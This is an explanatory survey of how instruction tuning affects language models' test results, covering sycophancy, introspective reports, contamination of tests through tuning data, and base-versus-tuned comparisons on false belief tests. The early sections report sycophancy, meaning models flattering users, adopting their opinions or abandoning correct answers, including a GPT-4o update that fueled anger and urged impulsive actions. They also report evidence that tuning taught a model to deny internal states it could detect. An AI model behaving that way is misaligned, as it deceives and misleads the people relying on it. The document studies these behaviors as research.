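A sycophantic model flatters users or adopts their opinions, even when the users are wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in preference data Anthropic had collected to make models more helpful. They described each pair of responses by 23 features, including whether a response matched the user's beliefs, and used these to predict which response people preferred. The predictions were right for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as accurate as those of a 52-billion-parameter preference model. Other things being equal, people favored the response that matched the user's beliefs.

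Later work suggests that this pressure to agree with users is uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, including the one from Anthropic. On average, the preferred responses were somewhat more validating than the rejected ones, but the two were often tied, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. A reward model trained on such data would learn to reward agreement more in some situations than in others.

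In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed measurement of when sycophancy arises. They tested three open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) after each stage of training. One test measures whether a model gives up a correct answer on mathematics or medicine when the user disputes it. In another, users describe themselves and their beliefs, and the model must then choose between two positions. The third scores personal advice for validating the user, avoiding direct guidance and accepting the user's assumptions. The table gives averages over the three models, with higher figures meaning more sycophancy.

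| Test | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Adopts the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Sycophantic advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Most of the increase in sycophantic advice came during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training. The base models already sided with the user on about 72% of opinion questions. They also gave up correct answers more often than the tuned models did, though a base model might change its answer after any second question, whether or not the user objected. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

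This is fairly strong evidence that preference training was not the main source of sycophancy in these three models, but weaker evidence that raters had little to do with it. Earlier raters' preferences could have reached the models through SFT answers written by tuned models, or through instruction data in pretraining. The preference stage also used DPO or a related method, so the study didn't test a separate reward model of the kind used for InstructGPT. Other rewards may matter too, since OLMo 3 adopted the user's opinion 81.8% of the time after preference training and 93.5% after a further stage of RLVR.

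A later update can also make a model much more sycophantic. OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that the model had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The programmer Simon Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in this update. That fits the account in which training amplifies what people like at the moment they respond, but it is OpenAI's own diagnosis, and outsiders can't retrain the model to check it. Willison (2025) notes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch. Psychologists who tested "GPT-4o" in different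 months may therefore have tested models with different habits.

Sycophancy can distort a test even if the questions contain no opinions. Suppose a model gets 60% of two-choice items right and changes its answer half the time when the researcher asks, "Are you sure?" If the researcher asks only after wrong answers, half of the 40% that were wrong become right, and the score rises to 80%. If the researcher asks after every answer, the score falls to 50%.

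### Reports about inner states

Questions about a model's own inner states are hard to rate because labelers can't check the answers. A developer can train a model to deny having thoughts or to describe them in detail, and both answers will sound equally sincere. Pretraining text is full of people describing their inner lives, so even a base model can imitate introspection.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found a way to check one kind of report that models make about their internal states. To get a pattern that represents capital letters or shouting, for example, he subtracted a model's internal activations on a control text from its activations on a text in capital letters. He then added such patterns to a model's activations and asked it whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best performers, detected the injection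 and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. They sometimes reported the injection before they had written anything from which they could have inferred it.

Tuning made a large difference. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part, and versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals did better. Each version shared a base model with its ordinary counterpart, so the differences in their reports came from tuning rather than pretraining.

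The experiments in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) include base models. The researchers compared how often a model reported an injected thought when there was one and when there wasn't. They also tried removing the "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's activations associated with refusing, from a tuned model. The table gives the results for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

| Version | Reported a thought after an injection | Reported a thought without one |
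|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
| Tuned | 10.8% | 0% |
| Tuned, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The base model reported more of the injected thoughts than the ordinary tuned model, but this isn't evidence of better introspection, because it was just as likely to report a thought when the researchers had injected nothing. The tuned model rarely reported a thought, but its reports were reliable. When the researchers removed its refusal direction, it reported far more of the injections, which suggests that tuning had taught it to deny things it could detect.

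Tuning also seems to have given the model the ability to detect injections. In OLMo 3.1, the model after SFT was 11.5 percentage points more likely to report a thought when there was no injection than when there was one. After DPO, it was 9.8 points more likely to report one when there was an injection. The researchers then trained the SFT version on 5,000 preference pairs. DPO produced an advantage of 14.4 points, while imitating only the preferred answers left the model worse than chance, so something about comparing better answers with worse ones mattered. The effect remained when any one subject area was removed from the pairs, so the model was probably not just learning what to say about its inner states.

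The team also trained tuned models on preference pairs that favored affirming thoughts and inner states over denying them, and correct detection increased substantially. So developers can train a model to affirm or deny having thoughts and inner states, and training it to affirm them may also make some of its reports more accurate.

These experiments test a narrow ability, and Lindsey does not try to settle whether the models have experiences. He warns that they may invent the details they add to a correct report, such as that an injected thought feels "overly intense". Researchers can check a model's reports of an injected concept by comparing its answers with and without the injection. Nobody has a comparable control for a question such as whether a model is conscious, so a tuned model's yes or no is very weak evidence.

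### Test questions that enter the training data

People also type test questions into chatbots, and developers can train on what users type. For example, a psychologist might try a faux pas story on a chatbot and mark its hedged answer as bad. A labeler might later write a better answer to the same story, which the developer adds to the tuning data. If the next version passes, anyone who repeats the test will see an improvement, but the model may have learned only the answer to that story.

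Parts of the route from test items to tuning data are documented. OpenAI's customers supplied all the prompts for InstructGPT's reinforcement learning. Strachan and colleagues entered their test items for the GPT models through ChatGPT's web interface and later posted the items and coded responses online. Some of these items may have reached a later model's tuning data, but this is only a suspicion because OpenAI doesn't publish that data.

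Tuning data makes the usual precautions against memorized answers less reliable. A researcher may choose a test published after a model's pretraining text ends, but the developer could have collected feedback on its questions since then. Searching the pretraining text for the questions would not reveal this. Even newly written questions could end up in the tuning data once someone submits them to a chatbot whose developer keeps the conversations.

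A researcher can check the repair of a failure by writing a story with the same logic but different people and objects. If the model passes only the original story, the repair was specific to that story.

A model that passes the new story may still have learned a rule for the whole test, since "The speaker didn't know" is the right answer to every standard faux pas story, including new ones. Strachan and colleagues acknowledge that new items are a limited safeguard on tests with such a regular structure. Stories in which the speaker did know are a better check, because a model that has only learned the rule will get them wrong.

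## How to compare a base model with its tuned version

A researcher who suspects that tuning changed a test result can give the same test to the base model. The comparison isolates the effect of tuning only if the two versions differ in nothing else and the test suits both equally well. Both conditions are hard to meet, and the choice of prompt or scoring rule can determine which version scores higher.

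### Matching the two models

The two versions should share an architecture and a pretraining run, which davinci and text-davinci-002 did not. Sometimes a matching version isn't available. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) compared five tuned models with their base versions but had to leave out Phi-4 because Microsoft had withheld its base version over safety concerns.

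A tuned model has often been through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training such as DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A researcher who tests only the first and last versions can measure the effect of the whole sequence but can't tell how much each stage contributed.

| Version | Score | Change from the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 60% | |
| After SFT | 72% | +12 points |
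| After DPO | 73% | +1 |
| After RLVR | 78% | +5 |

Someone who saw only 60% and 78% might attribute the 18-point gain to training on human preferences, when that stage contributed one point. Developers of some open models release a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each stage, so a researcher can fill in the whole table.

The one-point difference shows the effect of DPO on a model that had already been through SFT. DPO might have had a larger or smaller effect if applied directly to the base model. The difference also combines two effects, because the preference pairs contain new text as well as judgments about which text is better. To separate them, a researcher can train a second copy of the SFT checkpoint on the preferred answers alone. Small differences between neighboring checkpoints are also somewhat unreliable, because developers usually release only one run of each stage,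 and a second run with the examples in a different order might give a slightly different model.

The researcher also needs to know what the tuning data contained and who labeled it. Open models such as OLMo 2 may learn from preferences that another AI system supplied, with no human rater directly involved. The effect of the preference stage is then evidence about the AI judge's preferences, which may differ from people's. To study human feedback in particular, a researcher could take one SFT checkpoint, collect pairs of answers, and have both people and an AI judge choose the better answer in each pair. Training one copy of the checkpoint on the people's choices and another on the AI judge's choices would show how much the source of the labels matters.

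### Choosing the prompt

The prompt "Sean thinks the book is in the" suits a base model because the next word is the answer. A tuned model has had more training on questions in a chat template, the fixed set of markers that separates a user's message from the model's reply. Given only the unfinished sentence, it may comment on the story or ask what the user wants. A base model asked "Where does Sean think the book is?" may write more questions instead of answering.

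In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) measured how much the prompt matters. They used pairs of sentences such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", where the first is more plausible. In one condition, they asked no question and checked whether a model gave the plausible sentence a higher probability. In the others, they asked about plausibility in four different ways. The table gives the results for Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters.

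| Method | Chance | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question, probabilities of the two sentences | 50% | 82% | 73% |
| Which of the two sentences is more plausible? | 50% | 63% | 84% |
| Is this sentence plausible? (with a definition of "plausible") | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| How plausible is this sentence, from 1 to 7? | 50% | 46% | 61% |
| Is this sentence plausible? (without a definition) | 25% | 14% | 46% |

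The base model is nine points ahead in the first row, and the tuned model is 21 points ahead in the second. With each model's best method, the scores are 82% and 84%, a difference that could be due to chance. On this evidence, tuning barely changed how well Mistral could distinguish plausible events from implausible ones, but it did change which method showed that ability best.

Tuned models don't always do better than their base versions when tested with questions, however. Kauf and colleagues also tested Falcon and MPT, two other models of the same size. Both performed at chance on every question, before and after tuning, but still assigned a higher probability to the plausible sentence in 71% to 79% of these pairs.

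A researcher can give both versions identical prompts or find the best prompt for each. With identical prompts, any difference in the output comes from the training. But that difference includes how well the training prepared each version for that prompt, which may have nothing to do with plausibility or beliefs. Using the best prompt for each version comes closer to comparing their underlying capacities. But nobody knows when they have found the best prompt, and a researcher who expects the tuned model to do better may stop looking sooner for the base model's best prompt.

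Searching for prompts also inflates scores. Consider ten prompts that all have a true accuracy of 60%, each tested on 50 stories. The standard error of each score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 6.9 percentage points

If the ten results are independent, the highest will be about 1.5 standard errors above the average, or roughly 71%. Testing the prompts on the same stories reduces this inflation but doesn't eliminate it. Researchers can avoid it by trying the same number of prompts on each version, choosing the best prompt for each with one set of stories, and reporting scores from another set.

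Researchers should report results both with identical prompts and with the best prompt for each model. The identical-prompt comparison measures how tuning changed the response to a particular input, which someone repeating a published experiment needs to know. The best-prompt comparison is better evidence about whether tuning added an ability. If the tuned model leads only with identical prompts, tuning probably made an existing ability easier to elicit.

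### Reading probabilities or asking questions

A researcher can also choose whether to score a model's continuation of a phrase or its answer to a question about the phrase. To test whether a model has learned that English verbs agree with their subjects, one can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". Or one can quote the phrase, ask which word is most likely to come next, and compare the same two probabilities after the question. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, call the second kind of test metalinguistic because the model has to judge language as well as use it.

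The study compared direct measurement with three kinds of metalinguistic prompt on four tasks. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two words, judge whether a single sentence was good English, and choose the better of two sentences. Direct measurement gave the best results in nearly every case. The further a prompt departed from just presenting the text, the less its results correlated with the direct ones. Models that performed above chance did better when they saw both sentences together than when they judged each one separately.

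Hu and Levy concluded that failing a metalinguistic prompt doesn't prove that a model lacks the linguistic knowledge being tested. Their results don't show how tuning affects the gap between a model's answers to these prompts and its knowledge, because three of their six models were instruction-tuned Flan-T5 models and the other three, from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series, didn't include a base model matched with its tuned version.

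A model can rank two sentences correctly by probability and then choose the wrong one when asked, so a wrong answer doesn't by itself show that the model lacks the information. The linguist Roni Katzir has objected to applying this distinction between competence and performance to language models. He argues that a tired person may make a grammatical mistake and correct it a moment later, but a model computes the same probabilities each time it gets the same text, and more time wouldn't help, so its failures are failures of competence. He is right that models don't have temporary lapses of this kind, but the two ways of testing the same model can still give different results.

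Direct probabilities depend on what the researcher wants to measure, but also on how common and how long the words are. Researchers reduce these unwanted effects by comparing sentences that differ in only one respect, or by averaging the log probability over an answer's tokens. Tuning can also distort the probabilities. Kauf and colleagues used direct probabilities to compare the base and tuned versions of three models on three sets of sentences. Of the nine comparisons, the base version scored significantly higher in two and the tuned version in one. The distortion is usually small for this kind of question.

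Some methods of comparing a model with its base version work only on open models, because companies can restrict access to closed ones. Hu and Levy report that two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI stopped letting users look up the probability of a token of their choice in one of its models.

### Demands that hide an ability

Psychologists use "task demands" to mean the parts of a test that are hard for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. If a child can divide but barely reads the language an arithmetic test is written in, the reading is a task demand. Larger numbers would also make the test harder, but they aren't a task demand because working with them is part of arithmetic.

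In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether task demands hurt weaker models more than stronger ones. They tested each of four abilities in two ways, using 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

| Ability | Version with more demands | Version with fewer demands |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a pattern of digits | Write the answer | Choose among fixed answers by probability |
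| Solving a puzzle with a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the right and tempting answers by probability |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Answer a question about the next word | Read the word's probability directly |
| Telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones | Answer a question about two sentences | Compare the two sentences' probabilities |

They expected the gap between the two versions to shrink as models grew, and they found a statistically significant effect for every ability except the puzzles. The grammar result was borderline (p = 0.046), and some of the smaller models were close to chance when asked about grammar directly, so the results for digits and word prediction are more convincing. In the Pythia family, the gap stayed about the same at all sizes on several tasks.

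Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points in its pretraining. On both tasks they tried, the ability showed up earlier when the test made fewer demands on the model. A researcher who asked the model to write its answers would have placed the ability later in training than one who compared probabilities.

All 13 models in the study were base models, so it doesn't show that tuning reduces task demands. But tuning gives a model a lot of practice at interpreting questions and producing answers, which were the demands in these tests. A base model may therefore be like the smaller models in the study, with an ability that doesn't show when it is asked a question. The lower-demand version of a test is the fairer measure of what a base model learned from text.

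### Population statistics and choosing the right verb

A carefully matched comparison can still mislead if the score discards information. Plečko and colleagues asked models about the US population, for example whether a person of a given age had ever used marijuana, and compared their answers with survey data. They tested their five matched pairs on 94 tasks. Each task broke down a yes-or-no fact, such as having diabetes, by two to five characteristics, such as age and income. In every pair, the tuned version's average score was at least as high as the base version's. Tuning raised the score from zero on several tasks and lowered it on a few, mostly in the DeepSeek and Gemma families.

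A score of zero here means that the model did no better than an uninformed guess. The researchers measured how far the model's probabilities were from the true ones, compared that with how far off the guess was, and set every negative score to zero. The guess was either 50% for everyone or whichever of 0% and 100% was closer to the overall average. If the true rate in a group is 30%, the best uninformed guess is 50%, which is 20 points off, so a model that is off by 20 points or more scores zero.

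| Model's probability | Distance from 30% | Score before the cutoff | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 points | −200 | 0 |
| 52% | 22 points | −10 | 0 |
| 45% | 15 points | 25 | 25 |

If tuning moved a model from 90% to 52%, the reported score would stay at zero despite a large improvement. If tuning moved it from 52% to 45%, the score would rise from zero to 25, and a reader might think the model had gained entirely new knowledge. A rise from zero on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a new ability. Unclipped scores would show how far each model moved.

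Scores also depended on how the researchers asked for an answer. On these 94 tasks, the best open tuned model averaged 17 out of 100 when they used its probabilities for the possible answers, and 33 when they had it choose a percentage range. The benchmark doesn't separate the stages of tuning, so it can't show whether human feedback contributed to the gains.

Hanna and Ameisen found that the result of comparing a base model with its tuned version can depend on the task, even within one family of models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) mainly studies whether models plan ahead, but it also compares base and tuned Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is". It should write "an", because the next word will be "accountant". In the other, it reads that 4 of 5 dogs left, and completes "Now there". It should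 write "is", because one dog remains.

The researchers measured accuracy separately for each word. Overall accuracy can be misleading, since a model that always writes "a" will be right most of the time. At 1.7 billion parameters and above, the base models were slightly better than the tuned models at producing "an" when it was needed. On the dog problems, both versions were good at producing "are", but only the tuned models became good at producing "is".

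The base models could do the subtraction, since they wrote the right number even after choosing the wrong verb, but they didn't use that number early enough to choose the right verb. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the first task resembles ordinary text, while the second involves mathematics, which tuning emphasizes. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. Hanna and Ameisen also left an instruction out of the base models' prompt for the dog problems, though they report that this made little difference. Someone who had run only one of these tasks could have concluded that tuning either slightly harms or greatly helps the ability to plan a word ahead, depending on the task.

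### Giving both models the same practice

A tuned model may also score higher because its training included tasks like the ones on the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It differs from leakage, in which the training data contains the test questions themselves. A developer who adds thousands of multiple-choice questions to the training data gives the model practice for every multiple-choice test, even if none of those questions appear in the tests.

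One way to compare the models fairly is to fine-tune each on the same set of task-relevant examples before testing. A model already trained heavily on similar examples should gain little, while one with no such training can catch up.

On the multiple-choice test MMLU, newer models had seemed to score higher than older ones with the same amount of computing power in pretraining. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that after the adjustment, old and new models followed the same trend, and accuracy began to rise at a much smaller model size. Researchers call an ability emergent if it seems to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Most of the cases of emergence in the study largely disappeared once all the models had practiced.

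A researcher could train the models on practice examples before comparing a base model with its tuned version, but this makes the result harder to interpret. If a base model passes after 5,000 practice examples, its pass is no longer direct evidence of what a model can learn from ordinary text. If the examples are false belief stories, the model may learn from them the ability the researcher wants to measure, or a shortcut that works on the test. The practice can also overwrite habits that came from tuning, such as hedging, which helps if those habits interfere with the test but not if the researcher is studying them.

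Practice material that shares the test's format but not its content reduces the first two problems. For a false belief test, a researcher could use short stories followed by a question with two possible answers, such as whether Maria bought the red coat or the blue one. Asking where an object really is would be a bad choice because it would train the models to give the real location, which is the wrong answer when a character has a false belief.

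Practice meant to teach a base model only the test's format might also teach something relevant, such as paying closer attention to who did what. Researchers can check this by giving a much smaller base model the same practice. If it also starts passing the false belief test, the practice probably taught more than the format. Researchers should report scores from both before and after the practice, since only the earlier scores describe the base model itself.

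### A design for a false belief test

A researcher could combine these precautions in a study of OLMo 2, testing the base model and the checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR. A checkpoint from before mid-training would also be useful, because it predates the instruction data that Ai2 added late in pretraining.

The test uses 200 new stories about a moved object, each in four versions. The first two are standard, and the other two change one detail so that a familiar pattern gives the wrong answer.

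| Version | What happens | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sean is away when Anna moves the book from the box to the basket | Box |
| Standard | Sean watches her move it | Basket |
| Altered | Sean is away, but Anna phones to tell him where she put it | Basket |
| Altered | Sean is in the room but asleep | Box |

A model that always names the first hiding place scores 50% on both kinds of story. A model that has learned to name the old place if the character was away, and the new place otherwise, scores 100% on the standard stories and 0% on the altered ones. The researcher also varies which place each story mentions first and last.

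Every model gets every story in two formats. One ends with "Sean thinks the book is in the", and the other asks in plain text where Sean thinks the book is, followed by "Answer:". The researcher scores each in two ways, by whether the log odds favor the right place and by the answer the model writes. Hedges and refusals count as wrong in the written score, but the researcher also reports them separately. These scores are the identical-prompt results. For the best-prompt results, the researcher tries the same number of other prompts on each version, including the chat template for the tuned ones, and picks the best one for each version using a separate set of stories.

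Hu and Frank used a regression to test whether the effect of model size depended on the method of evaluation. The same approach can test whether the effect of tuning does. For one base model and one tuned version, on the standard stories, the equation is

log [P / (1 − P)] = b₀ + b₁T + b₂Q + b₃W + b₄TQ + b₅TW + b₆QW + b₇TQW + u

P is the probability of a correct answer. T is 1 for the tuned model and 0 for the base model, Q is 1 for the question format, and W is 1 for written answers. The term u accounts for some stories being harder than others. Products such as TQ are interaction terms, which measure how much one factor's effect depends on another.

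The coefficient b₁ is the effect of tuning when the model completes a sentence and the researcher scores probabilities. The coefficient b₄ is how much that effect changes when the researcher asks a question instead. Suppose both versions get 75% of the completions right by probability, but on questions the base model gets 60% and the tuned model 75%. Ignoring differences between stories, b₁ is zero, and

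b₄ = log(0.75 / 0.25) − log(0.60 / 0.40) = log 3 − log 1.5 ≈ 0.69

So tuning doubles the odds of a correct answer to a question but doesn't change the odds of a correct completion. The coefficient b₅ measures how tuning's effect changes when the model has to write its answer, and b₇ measures any further change when the model has to write an answer to a question.

The researcher separates the stages by replacing T with three variables. The first is 1 for every checkpoint from SFT onward, the second from DPO onward, and the third only after RLVR. The second variable's coefficient measures the difference between the DPO and SFT checkpoints, which is the difference relevant to preferences. To include the altered stories, the researcher adds a variable for them and its product with each of the three stage variables.

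Detecting an interaction takes a lot of data. With 200 independent answers in each condition and accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 3.2 points for one score, 4.6 for the difference between two scores, and 6.5 for the interaction, which is the difference between two such differences. An interaction would have to be about 13 points to reach the usual threshold of significance. Using the same stories in every condition should reduce the interaction's standard error, but writing more stories is the surest way to detect a small interaction.

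The main patterns of results would have different meanings.

| Result | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions do equally well on completions scored by probability, but the base model trails on questions | Pretraining supplied the ability, and tuning made the model better at answering questions | Whether practice with unrelated questions closes the gap |
| The tuned model leads in every condition, on standard and altered stories | Tuning improved the ability to track beliefs | Which stage produced the gain, and whether its data included similar stories |
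| The tuned model leads on standard stories only | Tuning taught a pattern that fits the usual test | Whether the tuning data contains false belief tasks |
| The base model leads on completions and the tuned model on questions | Tuning made the probabilities less useful and the answers better | Whether the lead disappears when each version gets its best prompt |
| The tuned model trails only on written answers | It hedges, refuses or gives an answer the scoring misses | What the answers say |
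| Every version is near chance | The result provides little evidence about what text can teach | Whether a larger model passes |

If the base model is not clearly above chance on the altered stories too, the first pattern does not support learning from text, because the two versions may just rely on the same shortcut. A b₁ near zero is also weak evidence of no effect if its margin of error is wide, so the researcher should report the range of effects consistent with the data.

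## Base and tuned models on theory-of-mind tests

The first false belief scores for OpenAI's models seemed to rise with every round of tuning. In *Theory of Mind Might Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) tested the models on new false belief stories. Jones and colleagues report that, in the early results, the base model davinci got 40% right and the tuned model text-davinci-002 got 70%. Text-davinci-003 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning, got 90% and 95%.

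Tuning can't account for all 55 points, because davinci is not the base of text-davinci-002, and GPT-4 was a new model whose size OpenAI didn't disclose. It is also unclear whether the earliest model had been tuned. Kosinski's abstract calls it "GPT-3-davinci-001" and dates it to May 2020. The date fits the base model, but the name resembles text-davinci-001, which OpenAI had tuned.

The scores also fell when Kosinski made the test stricter. In later versions of the study, each task has a false belief story, three similar stories in which the character knows the truth, and reversed versions of all four. In the final version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), a model passes a task only if it gets all eight stories right. Some figures in the middle column come from a summary in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*.

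| Model | Early score | Revised score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| text-davinci-002 | 70% | 10% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 90% | 35% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 95% | 90% | 75% |

The 30-point lead of text-davinci-002 over davinci disappears in the revised scores. But the final scores understate how often weak models get single stories right, because a model passes a task only if it gets all eight stories right. If it gets each story right with probability p, independently of the others, it passes a task with probability p⁸. A model that is right on 60% of stories would pass about 1.7% of tasks, or fewer than one of the 40. By the same formula, the jump from 20% to 75% of tasks passed corresponds to a rise from about 82% to 96% on single stories.

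Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models as a by-product of their improving language skills. The high scores are poor evidence for this because they came from models that OpenAI had trained with human feedback.

### Children and cooperative communication

*Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) compares four base models and seven tuned models with 73 children aged 7 to 10. The tests were a story about a moved ball, a harder story about what one character thinks another believes, the strange stories test, and the Imposing Memory test, which has long stories followed by true-or-false questions about nested mental states and about plain facts.

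Most of the base models beat the children on the moved-ball test but scored at or below the children's level on the harder story. On the Imposing Memory test, every base model scored below the children, as did almost every tuned model, though GPT-4 was an exception. No base model reached the children's average score across all the tests, but several large tuned models did.

The researchers prompted the two groups of models differently. Tuned models got instructions and questions much like the children's, while base models mostly got sentences to complete, such as "Sally will look for the ball in the". On the Sally stories, the researchers then asked tuned models to explain their own answers. Base models wrote so many unusable answers that the researchers gave them the correct answer to explain. The base models also got two sample answers on the Imposing Memory test.

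These adjustments should have helped the base models, but the scoring put them at a disadvantage. On every test except Imposing Memory, the explanation was worth two of the three points. A base model that followed Sally's beliefs perfectly could therefore lose most of its score by explaining them badly, whereas tuned models have had a lot of practice at explaining.

Format mattered for tuned models too. In Kosinski's early results, text-davinci-003 scored 90%, but it did poorly on both Sally stories in van Duijn and colleagues' study. They think this is because Kosinski had it complete sentences, while they asked it open questions. The children's scores were also a low standard for comparison, averaging only 0.45 out of 1 on the moved-ball story, probably because the children had to read from a screen, type their answers and explain them.

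The study offers an explanation for the tuned models' lead. Human communication depends on cooperation, and as children grow up, people reward them for taking a listener's perspective and exclude them if they don't. Tuning similarly rewards answers that suit the user, so it might improve a model's ability to take another person's perspective into account, which theory-of-mind tests also require.

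If this explanation is right, tuning should help more with questions about mental states than with equally complicated questions about facts. The Imposing Memory test has both, and the base models scored below the children on both. A general difficulty with long prompts, which van Duijn and colleagues also suggest, would explain those low scores just as well. The first explanation also fits some tuned models badly. Flan-T5 was tuned on example answers, without anyone ranking its replies, yet it reached the children's level on the most deeply nested questions. Only one pair in the study, the two 7-billion-parameter Falcon models, consists of a base model and its own tuned version.

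### Forty-one open models

Two studies from 2026 make better comparisons, using open models and the 192 passages about moved objects first given to text-davinci-002. The larger study, *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), tested 41 models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. The researchers had all the models complete the same sentences and scored each model by log odds.

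They first tested whether a model's log odds depended on what the character had seen. For each model, they fitted two regressions, one with this information and one without it. They counted a model as sensitive if the information improved the fit by more than chance would explain, after correcting for running the test 41 times. Fourteen models (34%) were sensitive, all in the right direction.

| Who answered | Correct |
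|---|---|
| People | 82.7% |
| Best models | 74.5% |
| The 21 tuned models, asked a question in chat format | 62.0% |
| The 21 tuned models, completing a sentence | 59.4% |
| All 41 models, completing a sentence | 56.4% |

Tuned versions of OLMo 2 13B got the best score, the same as text-davinci-002's. The base version was also among the best performers.

Model size predicted accuracy, which rose by about eight points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Whether a model was tuned had no significant effect once the regression accounted for its size and the number of tokens in its training. The raw averages do differ, though. If all 41 models averaged 56.4% and the 21 tuned ones averaged 59.4%, the 20 base models must have averaged

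(41 × 56.4 − 21 × 59.4) / 20 ≈ 53.3%

The six-point gap may have little to do with tuning, because the base group includes the Pythia models, which are older, have no tuned versions, and are in some cases very small.

Sentence completion could put tuned models at a disadvantage, so Trott and colleagues also tested them with a question in each model's chat format. This raised their average score by a small but statistically significant 2.6 points. The best models did not improve, and none reached the human score.

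Trott and colleagues concluded that a model can learn some sensitivity to beliefs from the statistics of language. Twenty-one of the 41 models are poor evidence for this, because they were trained on more than ordinary text. The 14 models that showed sensitivity include some of these as well as models trained only on ordinary text, so that count can't support the conclusion by itself. The high score of the OLMo 2 13B base model is better evidence. So is a supplementary test of seven larger models, all of which were sensitive, including three base models (Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x7B).

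The tuned models are more useful for the study's other conclusion, that people do something the models don't. The researchers predicted each person's answer from a model's log odds and found that, for every model, adding what the character had seen improved the prediction. If these models can't account for people's answers even with the help of tuning, text alone is unlikely to have been enough for them. A different model might do better, and the study left out the leading closed models.

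### The effect of the word "thinks"

Half of the 192 passages end with a sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the", and the other half with one such as "John goes to get the book from the". *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 open models on the same passages and found that this difference had a large effect. "Thinks" made the models more accurate when the character had a false belief but less accurate when the character had seen the object moved and knew where it was.

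The researchers also tested OLMo 2 at checkpoints throughout its training. The table shows its accuracy at the end of pretraining, before mid-training. Each percentage is based on 48 passages, except in the last column, which averages the other four columns.

| Parameters | False belief, "goes to" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to" | True belief, "thinks" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
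| 1 billion | 25.0% | 29.2% | 77.1% | 75.0% | 51.6% |
| 7 billion | 4.2% | 56.2% | 100% | 68.8% | 57.3% |
| 13 billion | 54.2% | 93.8% | 89.6% | 18.8% | 64.1% |
| 32 billion | 83.3% | 97.9% | 75.0% | 35.4% | 72.9% |

The 13-billion-parameter model scored 94% on false belief passages with "thinks", where the old place is the correct answer, but it also chose the old place in 81% of the passages where the character had watched the move. Most of its high score came from a tendency to choose the old place after "thinks". Someone who tested it only on the false belief passages might wrongly conclude that it understands beliefs nearly perfectly.

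One way to remove this bias is to compare how often a model chooses the old place when the character was away and when the character was watching. The 32-billion-parameter model chooses it 98% and 65% of the time after "thinks", a difference of 33 points, and 83% and 25% of the time after "goes to", a difference of 58. Averaged over the two endings, the difference rises from 3 points in the smallest model to 15, 28 and 46 in the larger ones. People's accuracy of 82.7% implies a difference of about 65 points. So larger models are better at using what the character saw, even though they do worse on some true belief passages.

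The largest model's result is also some of the best evidence that a model can learn to track beliefs from text. It averaged 73%, close to text-davinci-002's 74.5%, before the mid-training that introduced FLAN's instructions. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training data and found no copies of the passages. But the data may well include other versions of the test, and the search can't rule out that the model learned the general pattern from them.

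The 7-billion-parameter model exceeded 80% on a grammar test within 25 billion tokens of training, but it needed at least 300 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what a person encounters, to stay above chance on the false belief passages.

English usage may explain the effect of "thinks". A speaker who is sure that Bo went to the store would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store". "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" suggests that Bo may not have gone. A model could learn from such sentences that "thinks" often comes before something untrue, and then choose the place where the object isn't.

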